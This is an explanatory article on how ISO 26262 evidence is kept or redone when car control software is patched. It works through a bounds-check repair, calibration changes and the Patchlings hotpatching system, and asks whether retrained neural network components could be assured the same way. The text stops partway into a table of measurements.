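# Hotpatching car control software and assuring retrained AI components: which ISO 26262 evidence practices carry over

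## How car control software is judged safe, and what retraining changes

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The main standard for cars is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. A manufacturer that follows it gathers evidence, before a car goes on sale, that the brakes, steering and other safety-related systems pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to revisit that evidence when it later changes the software. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) reports that an update to safety-critical software often needs months of re-validation. It also reports that the average car had about 200 million lines of code in 2020, twice as many as in 2015, and attributes 46% of US vehicle recalls in 2024 to software problems.

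Engineers wrote most of that code by hand or generated it from explicit designs. A growing part of a car's software comes from machine learning instead, and engineers change it by retraining it on new data.

### Tasks, deadlines and flash memory

An electronic control unit (ECU) is a small computer that runs one or more functions of a car. The ECU behind antilock brakes monitors the speed of each wheel. When a wheel locks, the ECU lowers the brake pressure and raises it again, up to 40 times a second according to the supplier Bosch's product page, *antilock braking system*. For stability control, the ECU checks 25 times a second whether the car is moving in the direction the driver wants, according to Bosch's *electronic stability program*.

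For this kind of work, a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one, so an ECU usually runs a real-time operating system, a compact program that starts each job at a fixed interval and decides which job gets the processor. Each recurring job is called a task. It has a period (how often it starts), a deadline (when it must finish, commonly its next start) and a worst-case execution time (the longest its code can take on that hardware). *Parametric Utilization Bounds for Implicit-Deadline Periodic Tasks in Automotive Systems* (von der Brüggen, Ueter and colleagues, 2017) lists the usual periods in cars, which range from 1 to 1,000 milliseconds. Each task has a fixed priority, and in the common arrangement a higher-priority task interrupts a lower-priority one.

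Even a tiny code change can make a task miss its deadline when the processor has time to spare, so engineers cannot approve a change just because it is small. Von der Brüggen and colleagues give an example with two tasks. Task A starts every 2 ms and needs 1 ms. Task B starts every 5 ms and needs 2 ms. A has priority because its period is shorter. Together they use 90% of the processor's time. B runs when A is idle, from 1 to 2 ms and from 3 to 4 ms, and finishes in time. If B needs one microsecond more, it is still unfinished when A starts again at 4 ms. A then runs until 5 ms, so B misses its 5 ms deadline, although almost 10% of the processor's time is still free.

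Real ECUs run much more software. *From Timing Budgets to WCETs* (Denzinger, Becker and Ulbrich, 2026) describes ECUs with thousands of small software units, which developers group into periodic tasks and assign to processor cores. Safety depends more on some units than on others. ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference between them, meaning that a fault in one must not cause another to violate a safety requirement.

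The ECU's program, or firmware, usually sits in NOR flash, which keeps its contents without power. Liu and colleagues explain that the processor can run instructions straight from this memory without first copying them into working memory. Writing to flash is slow and somewhat dangerous. The flash controller must erase a whole sector, which sets every bit to 1, and then turn selected bits to 0 a few cells at a time. Meanwhile, the processor cannot read that bank of flash, so it cannot run code stored there. If the power fails halfway, the ECU may be left with a corrupt program and never start again. A conventional update therefore takes the ECU out of service, rewrites the flash and reboots. A hotpatch is a code change that takes effect in a running system without a restart or a full rewrite.

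### Grading a braking hazard

In ISO 26262 a hazard is a potential source of harm that malfunctioning behaviour causes. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, worked through the hazards of an ordinary brake system for the US road safety regulator. One of them is a loss of control over the car's longitudinal motion, which is its speeding up and slowing down. The analysts imagined it striking while a driver brakes hard at 40 to 100 km/h, in heavy traffic, on a road with moderate bends. They then rated three things:

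- **Severity**, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A collision at that speed could kill, so they chose S3.
- **Exposure**, from E0 to E4, the probability of being in the situation where the malfunction would do harm. Such braking could plausibly take up more than 10% of driving time, which gives E4.
- **Controllability**, from C0 to C3, the ability of the driver or other people to avoid the harm by reacting in time. They judged the situation difficult or impossible to control, which is C3.

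A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, defines four levels, from A, the least stringent, to D. If none of the ratings is in a zero class, the sum of the three class numbers determines the level: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM (quality management) and needs no ASIL. The braking case scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it is ASIL D.

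In a second case from Becker and colleagues, the car yaws unexpectedly while the driver swerves and brakes hard at 100 to 130 km/h. Severity is again S3 and controllability C3, but drivers seldom make such manoeuvres, so exposure is only E2. The sum is 8, which gives ASIL B. The crash would be no less deadly, but the grade measures risk, which is lower when the situation is rare.

The study covered 201 driving situations and gave each of nine hazards the highest grade it reached in any of them. Four hazards were graded ASIL D. The method depends on judgement, and the analysts could not agree on the controllability of unintended acceleration. The grade also depends on which other systems in the car the analysts assume are working. Unintended yaw may deserve a higher ASIL as a steering hazard than as a braking hazard, because analysts of the brakes assume that the driver can still steer.

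Engineers derive a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement for the vehicle, from each hazard. They then derive more detailed requirements from the goals, and these inherit the ASIL. Becker and colleagues derived eight goals and 198 requirements for the brake system. The ASIL determines how much work the software needs. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software development techniques in the edition then in force, which recommended each technique more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. For example, running independent versions of a function in parallel was highly recommended at ASIL D, recommended at C and optional at A and B.

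All of this work feeds into a safety case, which ISO 26262 defines, as quoted in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, as an argument that functional safety "is achieved for items, or elements, and satisfied by evidence" from development. For the brakes, the argument would start from a goal such as keeping control of deceleration, split it into requirements on the sensors, control module and hydraulics, and attach to each requirement the tests, reviews and timing analyses that support it. The argument has to show only that there is no unreasonable risk, so some risk may remain. Most of the software evidence applies to one particular version, so after a change somebody has to work out which parts of it still hold.

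### Components that learn from data

A learned component is a software part whose behaviour depends on weights fitted to data. For example, to build a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking, developers collect camera images and mark the pedestrians in them. The detector is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training searches for the weights that make the detector's average error over all the marked images as small as possible, usually through many small adjustments. Developers usually then freeze the weights, and the car computes with them without changing them. Retraining means fitting the weights again, either by a short fine-tune that starts from the existing values or by training from scratch.

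The ordinary code in a neural network component only performs the arithmetic. No line contains the rule that a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. That behaviour comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights help the network recognise everything else. If the network misses people pushing bicycles at dusk, the developers have no faulty line to correct, so they add examples of the missed cases and retrain.

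Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters (essentially weights), which the company compresses to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit. ISO 26262 has a category for numbers that engineers load into finished software, called calibration data, and gives the engine's idle speed as an example. Weights resemble calibration data in form. However, an engineer can say what the idle speed does and test a range of values, while almost no single weight in a large network has a meaning of that kind.

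Developers use trained models to recognise pedestrians because, as Salay and colleagues point out, nobody can write a complete specification for that task. Partial rules are possible (a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall), but people mostly understand the category through examples. The training set therefore serves as the specification, and it is always incomplete. A trained model also makes some errors even when nothing has gone wrong in its development, and developers can only estimate the error rate statistically.

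Salay and colleagues' most important observation for updates is that training is unstable. It usually settles on one of many possible solutions, so retraining on the same data can produce different weights. Two solutions may behave alike and still differ greatly internally. Salay and colleagues conclude that this makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Their paper is from 2017, but the point still holds because it depends on how neural networks are trained. It applies more strongly to training from scratch than to a brief fine-tune, which may stay close to the old weights.

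It also matters how much of the driving a learned component takes over. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the traditional design as a pipeline with separate subsystems for perception, prediction, planning and control. A perception model covers only the first stage, turning sensor data into information about the world, such as a pedestrian's position, that testers can compare with what was really there.

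According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a planner uses the predicted paths of other road users, the car's location and map data to choose a route, then a manoeuvre, then a precise trajectory. In pipeline designs, route planning still relies mostly on written rules. A learned planner replaces some or all of the planning rules with a trained model. It is harder to test than a detector because several trajectories may be acceptable in the same traffic, and the car's choice affects what other drivers do next.

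An end-to-end driving model handles every step from sensor input to driving action. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one design that maps a camera image, some measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action. Other designs keep recognisable stages for perception and prediction but train them together for the final driving behaviour. Salay and colleagues objected that an end-to-end model has no software units, the separate pieces that ISO 26262 expects engineers to specify and test. Any structure that an analyst finds inside the model can change arbitrarily when developers retrain it on slightly different data.

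### Which standard covers what

Different standards cover a wheel-speed sensor that breaks and a detector that overlooks a pedestrian in fog. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning hardware failures and systematic faults such as programming errors, on the assumption that the intended function itself is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any such fault, because the specification was inadequate or the system does not perform well enough, and it names machine learning as a case where this matters. ISO concedes that these insufficiencies could also be read as systematic faults. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts and extends both standards for AI elements in vehicles but leaves the hazard analysis to them, so the pedestrian detector still gets its ASIL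 by the same procedure as the brakes.

ISO is revising these texts. Comments on a working draft of the next ISO 26262 vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2026), closed on 3 March 2026. On 7 October ISO registered two new projects, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), the first two parts of a full standard on AI safety in road vehicles. Until the new texts appear, manufacturers use the 2018 edition and the 2024 specification.

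### Can a retraining be bounded?

Liu and colleagues want to shorten the re-validation of written code by bounding what a patch can affect. If a patch can act only within certain tasks, and only for a known number of microseconds, engineers can concentrate on those tasks instead of verifying the whole system again. This works only if the bound holds. Engineers have a basis for bounding a patch because its code has locations, tasks call it, and its running time has a limit they can calculate.

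After retraining, timing is often easier to assure than behaviour. A network with the same layers performs the same arithmetic whatever its weights, so its worst-case execution time should barely change. Models that reason in text of varying length before they act are an exception. But new weights that fix the bicycle case may also change how the network responds to a child stepping out between parked cars, and developers cannot tell from the code which other responses have changed. Unless they can bound those changes in some other way, they have no obvious reason to check less than everything the component does. Can they bound the changes tightly enough to check a retraining in proportion to its size, as they would a patch?

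## What ISO 26262 asks for when released software changes

ISO 26262 has no short procedure for small changes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), which covers safety management, lets a manufacturer leave out a requirement only if it has adapted ("tailored") its safety activities and can show that the requirement does not apply, or if it has a rationale for not complying and somebody has evaluated that rationale. A manufacturer that wants to re-check only part of a changed program therefore has to justify the checks it skips.

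ISO 26262 is not a law. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (ZVEI, 2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, notes that a car does not need the standard to obtain type approval in Europe. Most contracts with electronics suppliers still require it. Under German liability law, a manufacturer may also have to pay damages if it cannot prove that its development was state of the art. In China, three new mandatory standards on emergency braking and automated driving make a review of functional safety documents a condition of market access, according to *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026), an article in the Chinese motor trade press. A chip maker's safety team told the publication that even moving a chip to another production line now requires assessing the vehicle's safety argument.

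### A missing bounds check

A small invented repair shows what the work involves. A braking ECU keeps a table of four correction factors, one for each wheel-speed sensor, numbered 0 to 3. A short function stores a new factor in the table. Two tasks call it:

- The brake task runs every 5 ms and adjusts all four factors as the tyres wear. It is ASIL D software.
- The diagnostic task runs every 100 ms at a lower priority. It stores a factor when a mechanic has fitted a new sensor and the workshop's tool sends a value for it. It has no ASIL.

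The function never checks the wheel number. If a faulty workshop tool sends wheel 7, the function writes past the end of the table and overwrites whatever is stored there, possibly the target brake pressure. The processor's memory protection hardware does not block the write because the function runs with the brake software's access rights. The repair adds a single comparison. If the wheel number is above 3, the function leaves the table unchanged and returns the status "rejected".

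### Working out what the change can affect

The repair starts as a change request. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, sets out the steps of change management in Clause 8: plan the process, submit the request, analyse it, evaluate it, then implement and document the change. The request gives the reason for the change and the exact software version it applies to. After the analysis, authorised people accept, reject or postpone the request, leaving a record of who decided what and why. This process assumes that software changes only when somebody decides to change it.

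Clause 7, on configuration management, requires the manufacturer to be able to identify and reproduce every work product of the released version, including the source files, compiler settings, test scripts and test results. Engineers can then compare the old and new versions and show that they differ in one function. This practice depends on repeatable builds, in which the same inputs produce the same program. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), on software development, mentions automated build systems as a way to achieve this, because they make software and test results comparable after a change. It also warns that using fast, iterative development methods does not justify omitting safety measures.

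The next step is an impact analysis, and all later steps depend on its result. Part 2 describes two kinds. In an item-level analysis, analysts determine whether the item, here the whole brake system, is new, modified, or unchanged in a modified environment (Clause 6.4.3). If something is modified, they work out how this affects functional safety. In an element-level analysis, engineers reusing an existing part determine whether it can still meet its safety requirements in its new context (Clause 6.4.4). The 2011 edition put the item-level analysis in Part 3, Clause 6, and older papers still cite it there.

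For the bounds check, the analysts have to trace at least three kinds of effect:

- **Data.** The function writes only to the table and returns a status. For wheel numbers 0 to 3 it stores exactly what it stored before.
- **Control.** The new status can reach both callers. The diagnostic task passes it on to the workshop tool. The brake task ignores it, which is safe only because the brake task takes its wheel numbers from a loop that runs from 0 to 3.
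- **Time.** Say the comparison takes at most 0.1 microseconds. Four calls then add 0.4 microseconds to each run of the brake task.

The timing effect spreads furthest because the brake task interrupts lower-priority tasks, so they may all finish later, including tasks that never call the function. The diagnostic task may have to wait for 20 runs of the brake task within its 100 ms period, which makes 8 microseconds of extra delay. Even a delay this small can matter, since a single extra microsecond was enough to cause a missed deadline in the two-task example of von der Brüggen and colleagues. The engineers therefore have to recalculate the timing of every lower-priority task on that processor core.

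The analysts use traceability, which Part 8 covers in Clause 6, to find the affected requirements and tests. Each safety requirement is linked to the requirement or safety goal it came from, the design that implements it, and the tests that verify it. Engineers can follow these links in both directions. Here, the analysts start from the faulty function and reach a requirement that valid wheel numbers run from 0 to 3, but find that no requirement covers any other number. They write one and link it to the higher-level requirement that diagnostics must not disturb braking. Traceability works only if people can break the software's behaviour down into separate written requirements, each with an identifiable place in the design, and if the links are correct. If an engineer forgot to record that the diagnostic task calls the function, the analysis would miss half of the problem.

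### Repeating the tests

Part 6 divides verification into the single software unit (Clause 9), the integration of units (Clause 10) and the complete program on its target hardware (Clause 11). For each ASIL, its tables mark a method "++" (highly recommended), "+" (recommended) or "o" (no recommendation for or against). These are stronger than ordinary recommendations, since a team has to give a rationale for its selection of methods. Some of the entries for units are:

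| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through (the author explains the code to colleagues) | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection (a formal review against set criteria) | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Statement coverage (tests execute every statement) | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage (tests take every branch both ways) | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC (tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself) | + | + | + | ++ |
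| Fault injection (testers introduce faults deliberately) | + | + | + | ++ |

Coverage measures such as MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) show which parts of the code the tests have exercised, so they could not reveal that the bounds check was missing. The old function had no branch for an invalid wheel number, and its tests could reach 100% coverage without trying wheel 7. A reviewer, or a test written from a requirement about invalid input, could have found the fault.

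The repaired function is ASIL D software because the brake task depends on it. The engineers inspect the new code, repeat all the function's earlier tests and add tests for wheels 3 and 4, which fall on either side of the limit, and for the largest number the input can hold. The new decision contains a single condition, so tests that take both branches also achieve MC/DC. The engineers then repeat the integration tests for the two callers and inject an invalid request from a workshop tool to see whether the brake data stay intact.

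Engineers do not have to repeat the unit tests of every unchanged function. Part 8 requires a regression strategy, which is a plan for repeating verification, fully or partially, after a change. Partial repetition assumes that unchanged code behaves as before when it gets the same inputs in time. This assumption is usually sound for written code, and engineers show that it holds in a particular case by analysing data flow, control flow and timing. A shorter set of tests on the complete program is still advisable because the analysis could be wrong.

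### Interference through memory and time

Freedom from interference matters here because the brake and diagnostic tasks share a processor and a function. According to ZVEI's summary, ISO 26262 mentions interference in memory, in timing and execution, and in communication. Engineers can either prevent interference or detect it in time and limit its effects. For instance, they can protect memory without special hardware by storing each safety-related value twice, once with every bit inverted, and comparing the copies whenever a task reads the value. At ASIL C and D they typically need a memory protection unit, which blocks forbidden writes.

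Another option is to develop all the software on the ECU to the highest ASIL that any of it requires, which removes the need for a separation argument. ZVEI notes that this increases the work and that errors can still spread, since software developed to an ASIL is not free of errors.

In the example, the engineers find that old evidence was false. The safety case for the released version included an argument that the diagnostic task could not corrupt brake data, but a workshop tool could have caused this all along. They have to correct the memory part of that argument and redo the timing part because of the extra microseconds, but the communication part is still valid. They also have good reason to check other functions that the diagnostic task can call for the same mistake. An analysis of only the new comparison's effects would miss those functions.

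Engineers doing an interference analysis assume that one piece of software can disturb another only through a limited number of known channels. In the released version, the engineers knew memory was one of these channels but overlooked one route through it.

### Tools and reused code

Under Clause 11 of Part 8, engineers consider whether a fault in a tool, such as a compiler or test tool, could introduce an error into safety-related software or fail to detect one, and how likely they would be to notice. The answers determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no further qualification, but engineers must qualify tools at levels 2 and 3. The methods ISO lists include experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how the tool's maker developed it, and validation of the tool itself.

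If the team builds the repaired program with the same compiler version and settings, the earlier confidence in the compiler carries over. If the team also upgrades the compiler, the change becomes much larger than the bounds check. Every function could then have new machine code, so unchanged source text would be weak evidence that the old test results still apply. Even without an upgrade, the extra instructions may move other functions to new addresses, so the finished program can differ in many places. Engineers can compare the compiled units before linking to confirm that only one has changed.

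Clause 12 covers the qualification of existing software components, such as a purchased mathematics library. The team specifies what the component has to do, tests it against that specification under normal and faulty conditions, and shows that it suits the intended use. This evidence is valid only while the implementation is unchanged. If the braking ECU uses such a library, the library stays qualified after the repair because the faulty function was not part of it. If it had been, the qualification would not cover the repaired version.

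In 2024 ISO added a separate specification for reusing existing software, ISO/PAS 8926, which is listed as published in BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*. The draft that ISO circulated beforehand had a subclause on changes to the design of such software. Clause 14 of ISO 26262 Part 8 also allows manufacturers some credit for trouble-free use in the field if they analyse later modifications.

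### Independent review and the updated safety case

Reviewers, auditors and an assessor examine the result. In ZVEI's account, reviewers check whether a piece of work achieves its purpose, and they are typically project members other than its author. Auditors check whether the company follows its safety processes. An assessor then judges whether the product is functionally safe, typically relying on the reviews and audits. Confirmation reviews, in Clause 6.4.10 of Part 2, cover the key documents, including the safety plan, the safety analyses and the safety case. The required independence rises with the ASIL. At ASIL D, the person who reviews the safety case must be independent, in management, resources and release authority, of the department responsible for it.

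Reviewers outside the project work from documents, so this step assumes that the record is complete enough for them to follow the reasoning. It also depends on who the reviewers are. ZVEI observes that there is no established qualification scheme for assessors and that the industry relies on experience and reputation. For the bounds check, an independent reviewer can help most by challenging the impact analysis, because an effect that the analysts overlooked will usually be missing from the test plan too.

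Finally, the team updates the safety case. It replaces the outdated results, corrects the argument about interference and explains why the remaining evidence still applies to the new version. The formal decision to release follows, under Clause 6.4.13. Here is how the evidence for the braking ECU divides:

| Evidence | After the repair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, safety goals and ASILs | Survives | The brakes do the same job in the same driving situations |
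| Software safety requirements | One addition | No requirement covered invalid wheel numbers |
| Inspection, tests and coverage of the function | Redone | The code has changed |
| Unit tests of other functions | Survive | Source and compiled code are the same |
| Integration tests of the two callers | Redone | Both can receive the new status |
| Timing analysis | Redone for the brake task and all lower-priority tasks on the core | The brake task takes longer |
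| Freedom from interference | Memory and timing parts redone | The old memory argument was false, and the timing has changed |
| Tool and library qualification | Survives | Same versions, used in the same way |
| Tests of the complete program | Selected tests repeated | They may catch an effect that the analysis missed |
| Braking tests in the vehicle | Mostly survive | Braking behaviour is the same for valid wheel numbers |
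| Safety case | Updated and reviewed | It has to describe the version that the manufacturer releases |

Most of the expensive evidence still applies. The old braking tests remain useful because the engineers can show that the repaired function treats valid wheel numbers exactly as before, and that the brakes never use invalid ones. If they could not show this, a successful test drive with the old version would provide little evidence about the new one.

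### When only the numbers change

Manufacturers often change a car's behaviour by editing data instead of code. ISO 26262 distinguishes two kinds of such data. Configuration data control how the program is built, for example by including or leaving out the code for a particular type of rear brake. Calibration data, such as an engine's idle speed, are added to the finished program and contain no executable code. Annex C of Part 6 sets the rules for both. ISO classes the annex as normative, so manufacturers that claim compliance must follow it.

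Antilock braking, for example, responds to slip, which measures how much more slowly a wheel turns than it would if it rolled freely at the car's speed. In a hypothetical calibration, the ECU lowers the brake pressure when slip exceeds 15% and raises it again when slip falls below 8%. An engineer wants to raise the 15% threshold to 17%, perhaps to suit a new tyre.

Under Annex C, the engineer first needs a specification of the value's purpose, valid settings, range (here perhaps 10% to 20%), scaling and units, and whether these depend on the operating state. The specification must also include known dependencies between values, even those in separate ECUs. For example, the threshold for lowering the pressure has to stay above the one for raising it, or the ECU would receive contradictory instructions. The data take their ASIL from the safety requirements that a wrong value could violate,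 so a threshold that could disable antilock braking needs the same care as the code that reads it.

The engineer then verifies that the new value is within its specified limits and compatible with the other values. Stored values can also change by accident, so the software needs a way to detect this, such as a plausibility check, a second stored copy or an error-detecting code.

How much testing a change needs depends on what the team has already verified. Annex C describes two routes for configuration data, and the same reasoning applies to the threshold. A team can verify the software in advance for the whole permitted range, so that for a later change it only has to show that the new value falls within that range. Alternatively, it can check that the data fall within the range and then test the program with those particular data.

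Verifying a range of parameter values requires some knowledge of how behaviour varies across it. Engineers can infer how the software behaves at 17% from tests at 10%, 15% and 20% only if nothing unusual happens between those values. Twenty parameters with ten settings each have 10^20 possible combinations, far too many to test, so engineers rely on knowing which values interact. Annex C covers only known dependencies. This approach works for a slip threshold because an engineer can explain what the threshold does. It is disputed whether the weights of a neural network could qualify for similar treatment.

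### Where the third edition stands

These clause numbers refer to the second edition, which ISO marked for revision in July 2024. The revision is now a draft international standard. A 12-week ballot on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) began on 14 October 2026 and so runs until early January 2027. The ballot on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), which contains guidelines, began the same day. Britain's standards body, BSI, also opened Parts 7, 8 and 9 to public comment that day.

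The publication date is uncertain. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides by the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, gives the last quarter of 2027 as likely. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the training and consulting firm Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028, but its timetable put the draft international standard in late 2027, about a year after the ballot on it began. The end of 2027 therefore looks at least plausible if the ballot brings no serious objections.

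The revision seems to keep the practices in Part 8 the same in outline, since the draft's scope lists the same supporting processes as the 2018 edition, including change management, configuration management, tool confidence and the qualification of software components. Part 6 may change more. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024), the certification company UL Solutions predicted that the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning, extend Annex C to the configuration of machine learning, and add guidelines on handling training data. UL Solutions made this forecast when work on the revision was beginning, so it is weak evidence of what the final text will contain. If it is right, the rules for calibration and configuration data will be among the most important parts of the revision for anyone who retrains a model.

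### What makes a partial re-check legitimate

The braking engineers could keep most of their evidence because they had a written specification, could trace the software's structure, and could show by analysis that the change had confined effects. The specification defines the correct result of each test. Until they wrote the requirement about invalid wheel numbers, nobody could have said whether a test with wheel 7 should end in "rejected". The specification also defines what "the same behaviour" means for wheels 0 to 3.

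Traceable structure lets analysts find everything that depends on a function. Callers that name the function in their code are easy to find. The task is harder when the program chooses which function to call at run time, because analysts then have to allow for every function and caller that could be involved.

Confinement is the hardest of these to establish, and code does not provide it automatically. ZVEI warns against connecting functional blocks through global variables, which many parts of a program can read and write, and notes that older software often couples safety-related and other functions tightly. In such a program, a one-line repair could have effects almost anywhere. Analysts then have to widen the re-check until they reach a boundary they can justify, and in badly coupled software they may have to re-check the whole ECU.

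## How a hotpatch is kept small enough to check

In October 2025, the manufacturer FCA US sent new software over the air to the telematics box, which handles the car's outside communications, in 24,238 Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which FCA US filed with the US road safety regulator, the new software could leave communication with the hybrid control processor incomplete. That processor might then reset on the road, and the car could lose drive power without warning. An impact analysis limited to the telematics box would have missed this effect on the hybrid processor. The regulator had more than 200 complaints by 14 October, although FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries. Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, reported that rolling back the update fixed the problem.

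Patchlings, the hotpatching system that Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and Bosch presented in May 2026, sets some limits on a patch before anyone writes it. The released firmware already has places where a patch can attach, includes a way to restrict it to certain tasks, and leaves spare time for it to run.

### Places where a patch can attach

Before release, a tool inserts a placeholder of 8 to 10 lines of ordinary code at the start of each C function. A task's main function gets three placeholders, one each for the code that runs once at the start, the code that repeats every period and the code that runs at the end. Because the tool works on source code, engineers can review what it adds and still trace each piece of machine code back to its source.

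Suppose the braking ECU with the missing bounds check had Patchlings built in. The developers write a patch that compares the wheel number with 3 and rejects anything higher, and they assign it to the diagnostic task only. When that task calls the faulty function, the following happens:

1. The placeholder reads a 32-bit variable that has one bit for each task. The diagnostic task's bit is 1, meaning that the task has at least one patch, so the placeholder calls the dispatcher, a function that all placeholders share.
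2. The dispatcher reads the link register, where the processor keeps the address it will return to. This address identifies the placeholder that made the call, and the dispatcher looks it up in a table of patches.
3. The patch's record in the table includes a task mask, again with one bit per task. The diagnostic task's bit is 1, so the dispatcher runs the patch.
4. The patch returns a status code. Depending on the code, the placeholder runs the original function or skips it, and keeps its result or replaces it (here with "rejected").

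When the brake task calls the same function, its bit in the 32-bit variable is 0, so the placeholder goes straight to the original code. If the brake task had another patch, the placeholder would call the dispatcher, but the dispatcher would not run the bounds-check patch because that patch's mask leaves out the brake task.

A patch can run before the original function or replace all of it, but it cannot jump into the middle, so developers must replace a whole function even to change one line halfway through it. This restriction makes the control flow easy to follow. The dispatcher chooses which code to call at run time, which usually makes dependencies harder to trace, but the patch table lists all the code it can call. Liu and colleagues also followed coding rules that suit ASIL D: every Patchlings function has one entry and one exit, no function calls itself, and the compiler reserves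 all memory in advance.

### Restricting the patch to certain tasks

The mask should reduce functional testing. After an ordinary update, both tasks would use the new function, so engineers would have to repeat the integration tests for both. With the mask, the brake task runs the same instructions as before, so only the diagnostic task needs new tests.

However, the brake task still uses the faulty function. The engineers have to show that the task never passes a wheel number above 3, which here follows from its loop. If they could not show this, they would have to add the brake task to the mask and give up the saving. The ECU also now runs two versions of the function, so the configuration records have to show which version each task uses.

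### A time allowance for each task

Even with the mask, a slower diagnostic task can delay every lower-priority task on the core. Patchlings therefore reserves time for patches by giving each task a timing buffer, which engineers include in the timing analysis before release. While a task has no patch, the processor fills the buffer by looping through instructions that do nothing. When a patch runs, the dispatcher subtracts the patch's worst-case execution time from the buffer, and the processor idles only for the remainder.

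Suppose a task's own work takes at most 200 microseconds (µs) per cycle and its buffer is 10 µs, the value in Liu and colleagues' sample code for periodic work. The engineers then analyse the schedule as if the task needed 210 µs.

| Patches that run in one cycle | Own work | Patches | Idle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 µs | 0 µs | 10 µs | 210 µs |
| One of 7 µs | 200 µs | 7 µs | 3 µs | 210 µs |
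| One of 7 µs and one of 4 µs | 200 µs | 11 µs | 0 µs | 211 µs |

With one patch, the task stays within the time the engineers analysed, so the other tasks are not affected. A second patch of 4 µs takes the total 1 µs over that limit, so the engineers have to shorten a patch or redo the timing analysis for this task and all lower-priority tasks on the core. They could keep both patches as they are if they proved that the two never run in the same cycle. A patch to a function that the task calls several times per cycle takes time from the buffer at every call.

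Liu and colleagues use one buffer per task, which all the functions that the task calls can share. They first considered a buffer for each function but dropped the idea because a function's running time depends on which task calls it and with what inputs, and because a buffer large enough for new logic would waste time in every function.

The reserve takes up processor time even if no one issues a patch. For a task that runs every 500 µs, a 10 µs reserve uses 2% of the processor. Some schedules, such as the two-task example of von der Brüggen and colleagues, have no room for one.

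When a patch replaces a function, developers can safely subtract from the patch's worst-case time only the time that the original is certain to take in the patched task. Liu and colleagues tell them to subtract the original's worst-case time, since the original no longer runs. This can understate the time the patch adds, because the original may have been quick in the cycle where the rest of the task is slowest. If the original takes 40 µs at worst but only 1 µs in that cycle, a replacement that takes 30 µs would be counted as shortening the task by 10 µs, although it makes that cycle 29 µs longer.

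A patch can also shift events within a task. The task as a whole takes the same time, because the idle time at the end of each cycle absorbs the delay, but if a 7 µs patch runs before the task sends a message, the message goes out up to 7 µs later. This will seldom matter, but engineers should check it wherever another task or ECU depends on the exact moment. A patch that finishes much sooner than the code it replaces can make events happen too early, so Liu and colleagues advise developers to add a delay to it.

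### Adding to flash without erasing it

Patchlings stores patches in a part of the flash memory that is blank when the car leaves the factory, so the ECU can write there without erasing anything first. It adds each new patch after the last one and never changes an existing patch or the original firmware. A background task with the lowest priority writes the patches.

To protect against power failures, the ECU writes the patch's code first and then its record in the patch table, so a valid record always points to complete code. A power failure during a write damages at most one sector. At the next start, the ECU checks the records and looks for stray data after the last complete patch. If it finds damage, it copies the sector's good contents to a spare sector, erases the damaged sector, copies the contents back and erases the spare.

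The power may fail again during this repair, so the ECU fills the spare sector from back to front. If the beginning of the spare sector contains data at the next start, the copy must be complete, and the ECU can safely continue with the erase.

Storing patches this way also preserves evidence. The released firmware stays bit-for-bit identical, so engineers do not need to compare old and new machine code as they would after a rebuild.

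| Bound | Work it should save | What engineers still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Task mask | Functional tests of other tasks that call the same function | Those tasks cannot trigger the fault, and the patch does not change data they use |
| Timing buffer | A new timing analysis of the whole system | The worst-case times are right, and the patches fit in the buffer |
| Running or skipping whole functions | A search for hidden jumps between old and new code | The patch does everything that the skipped code did, apart from the fault |
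| Append-only storage | Verification of a rebuilt program | The schedule can absorb the pauses while the ECU writes to flash |

### Measurements on a test board

Liu and colleagues built a prototype on an NXP S32K148 evaluation board. Its single-core processor, 256 KB of working memory and 2 MB of flash are similar to those of many ECUs. They used two real-time operating systems, FreeRTOS and Zephyr.

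| Measurement | FreeRTOS (48 MHz) | Zephyr (80 MHz) |
|---|---|---|
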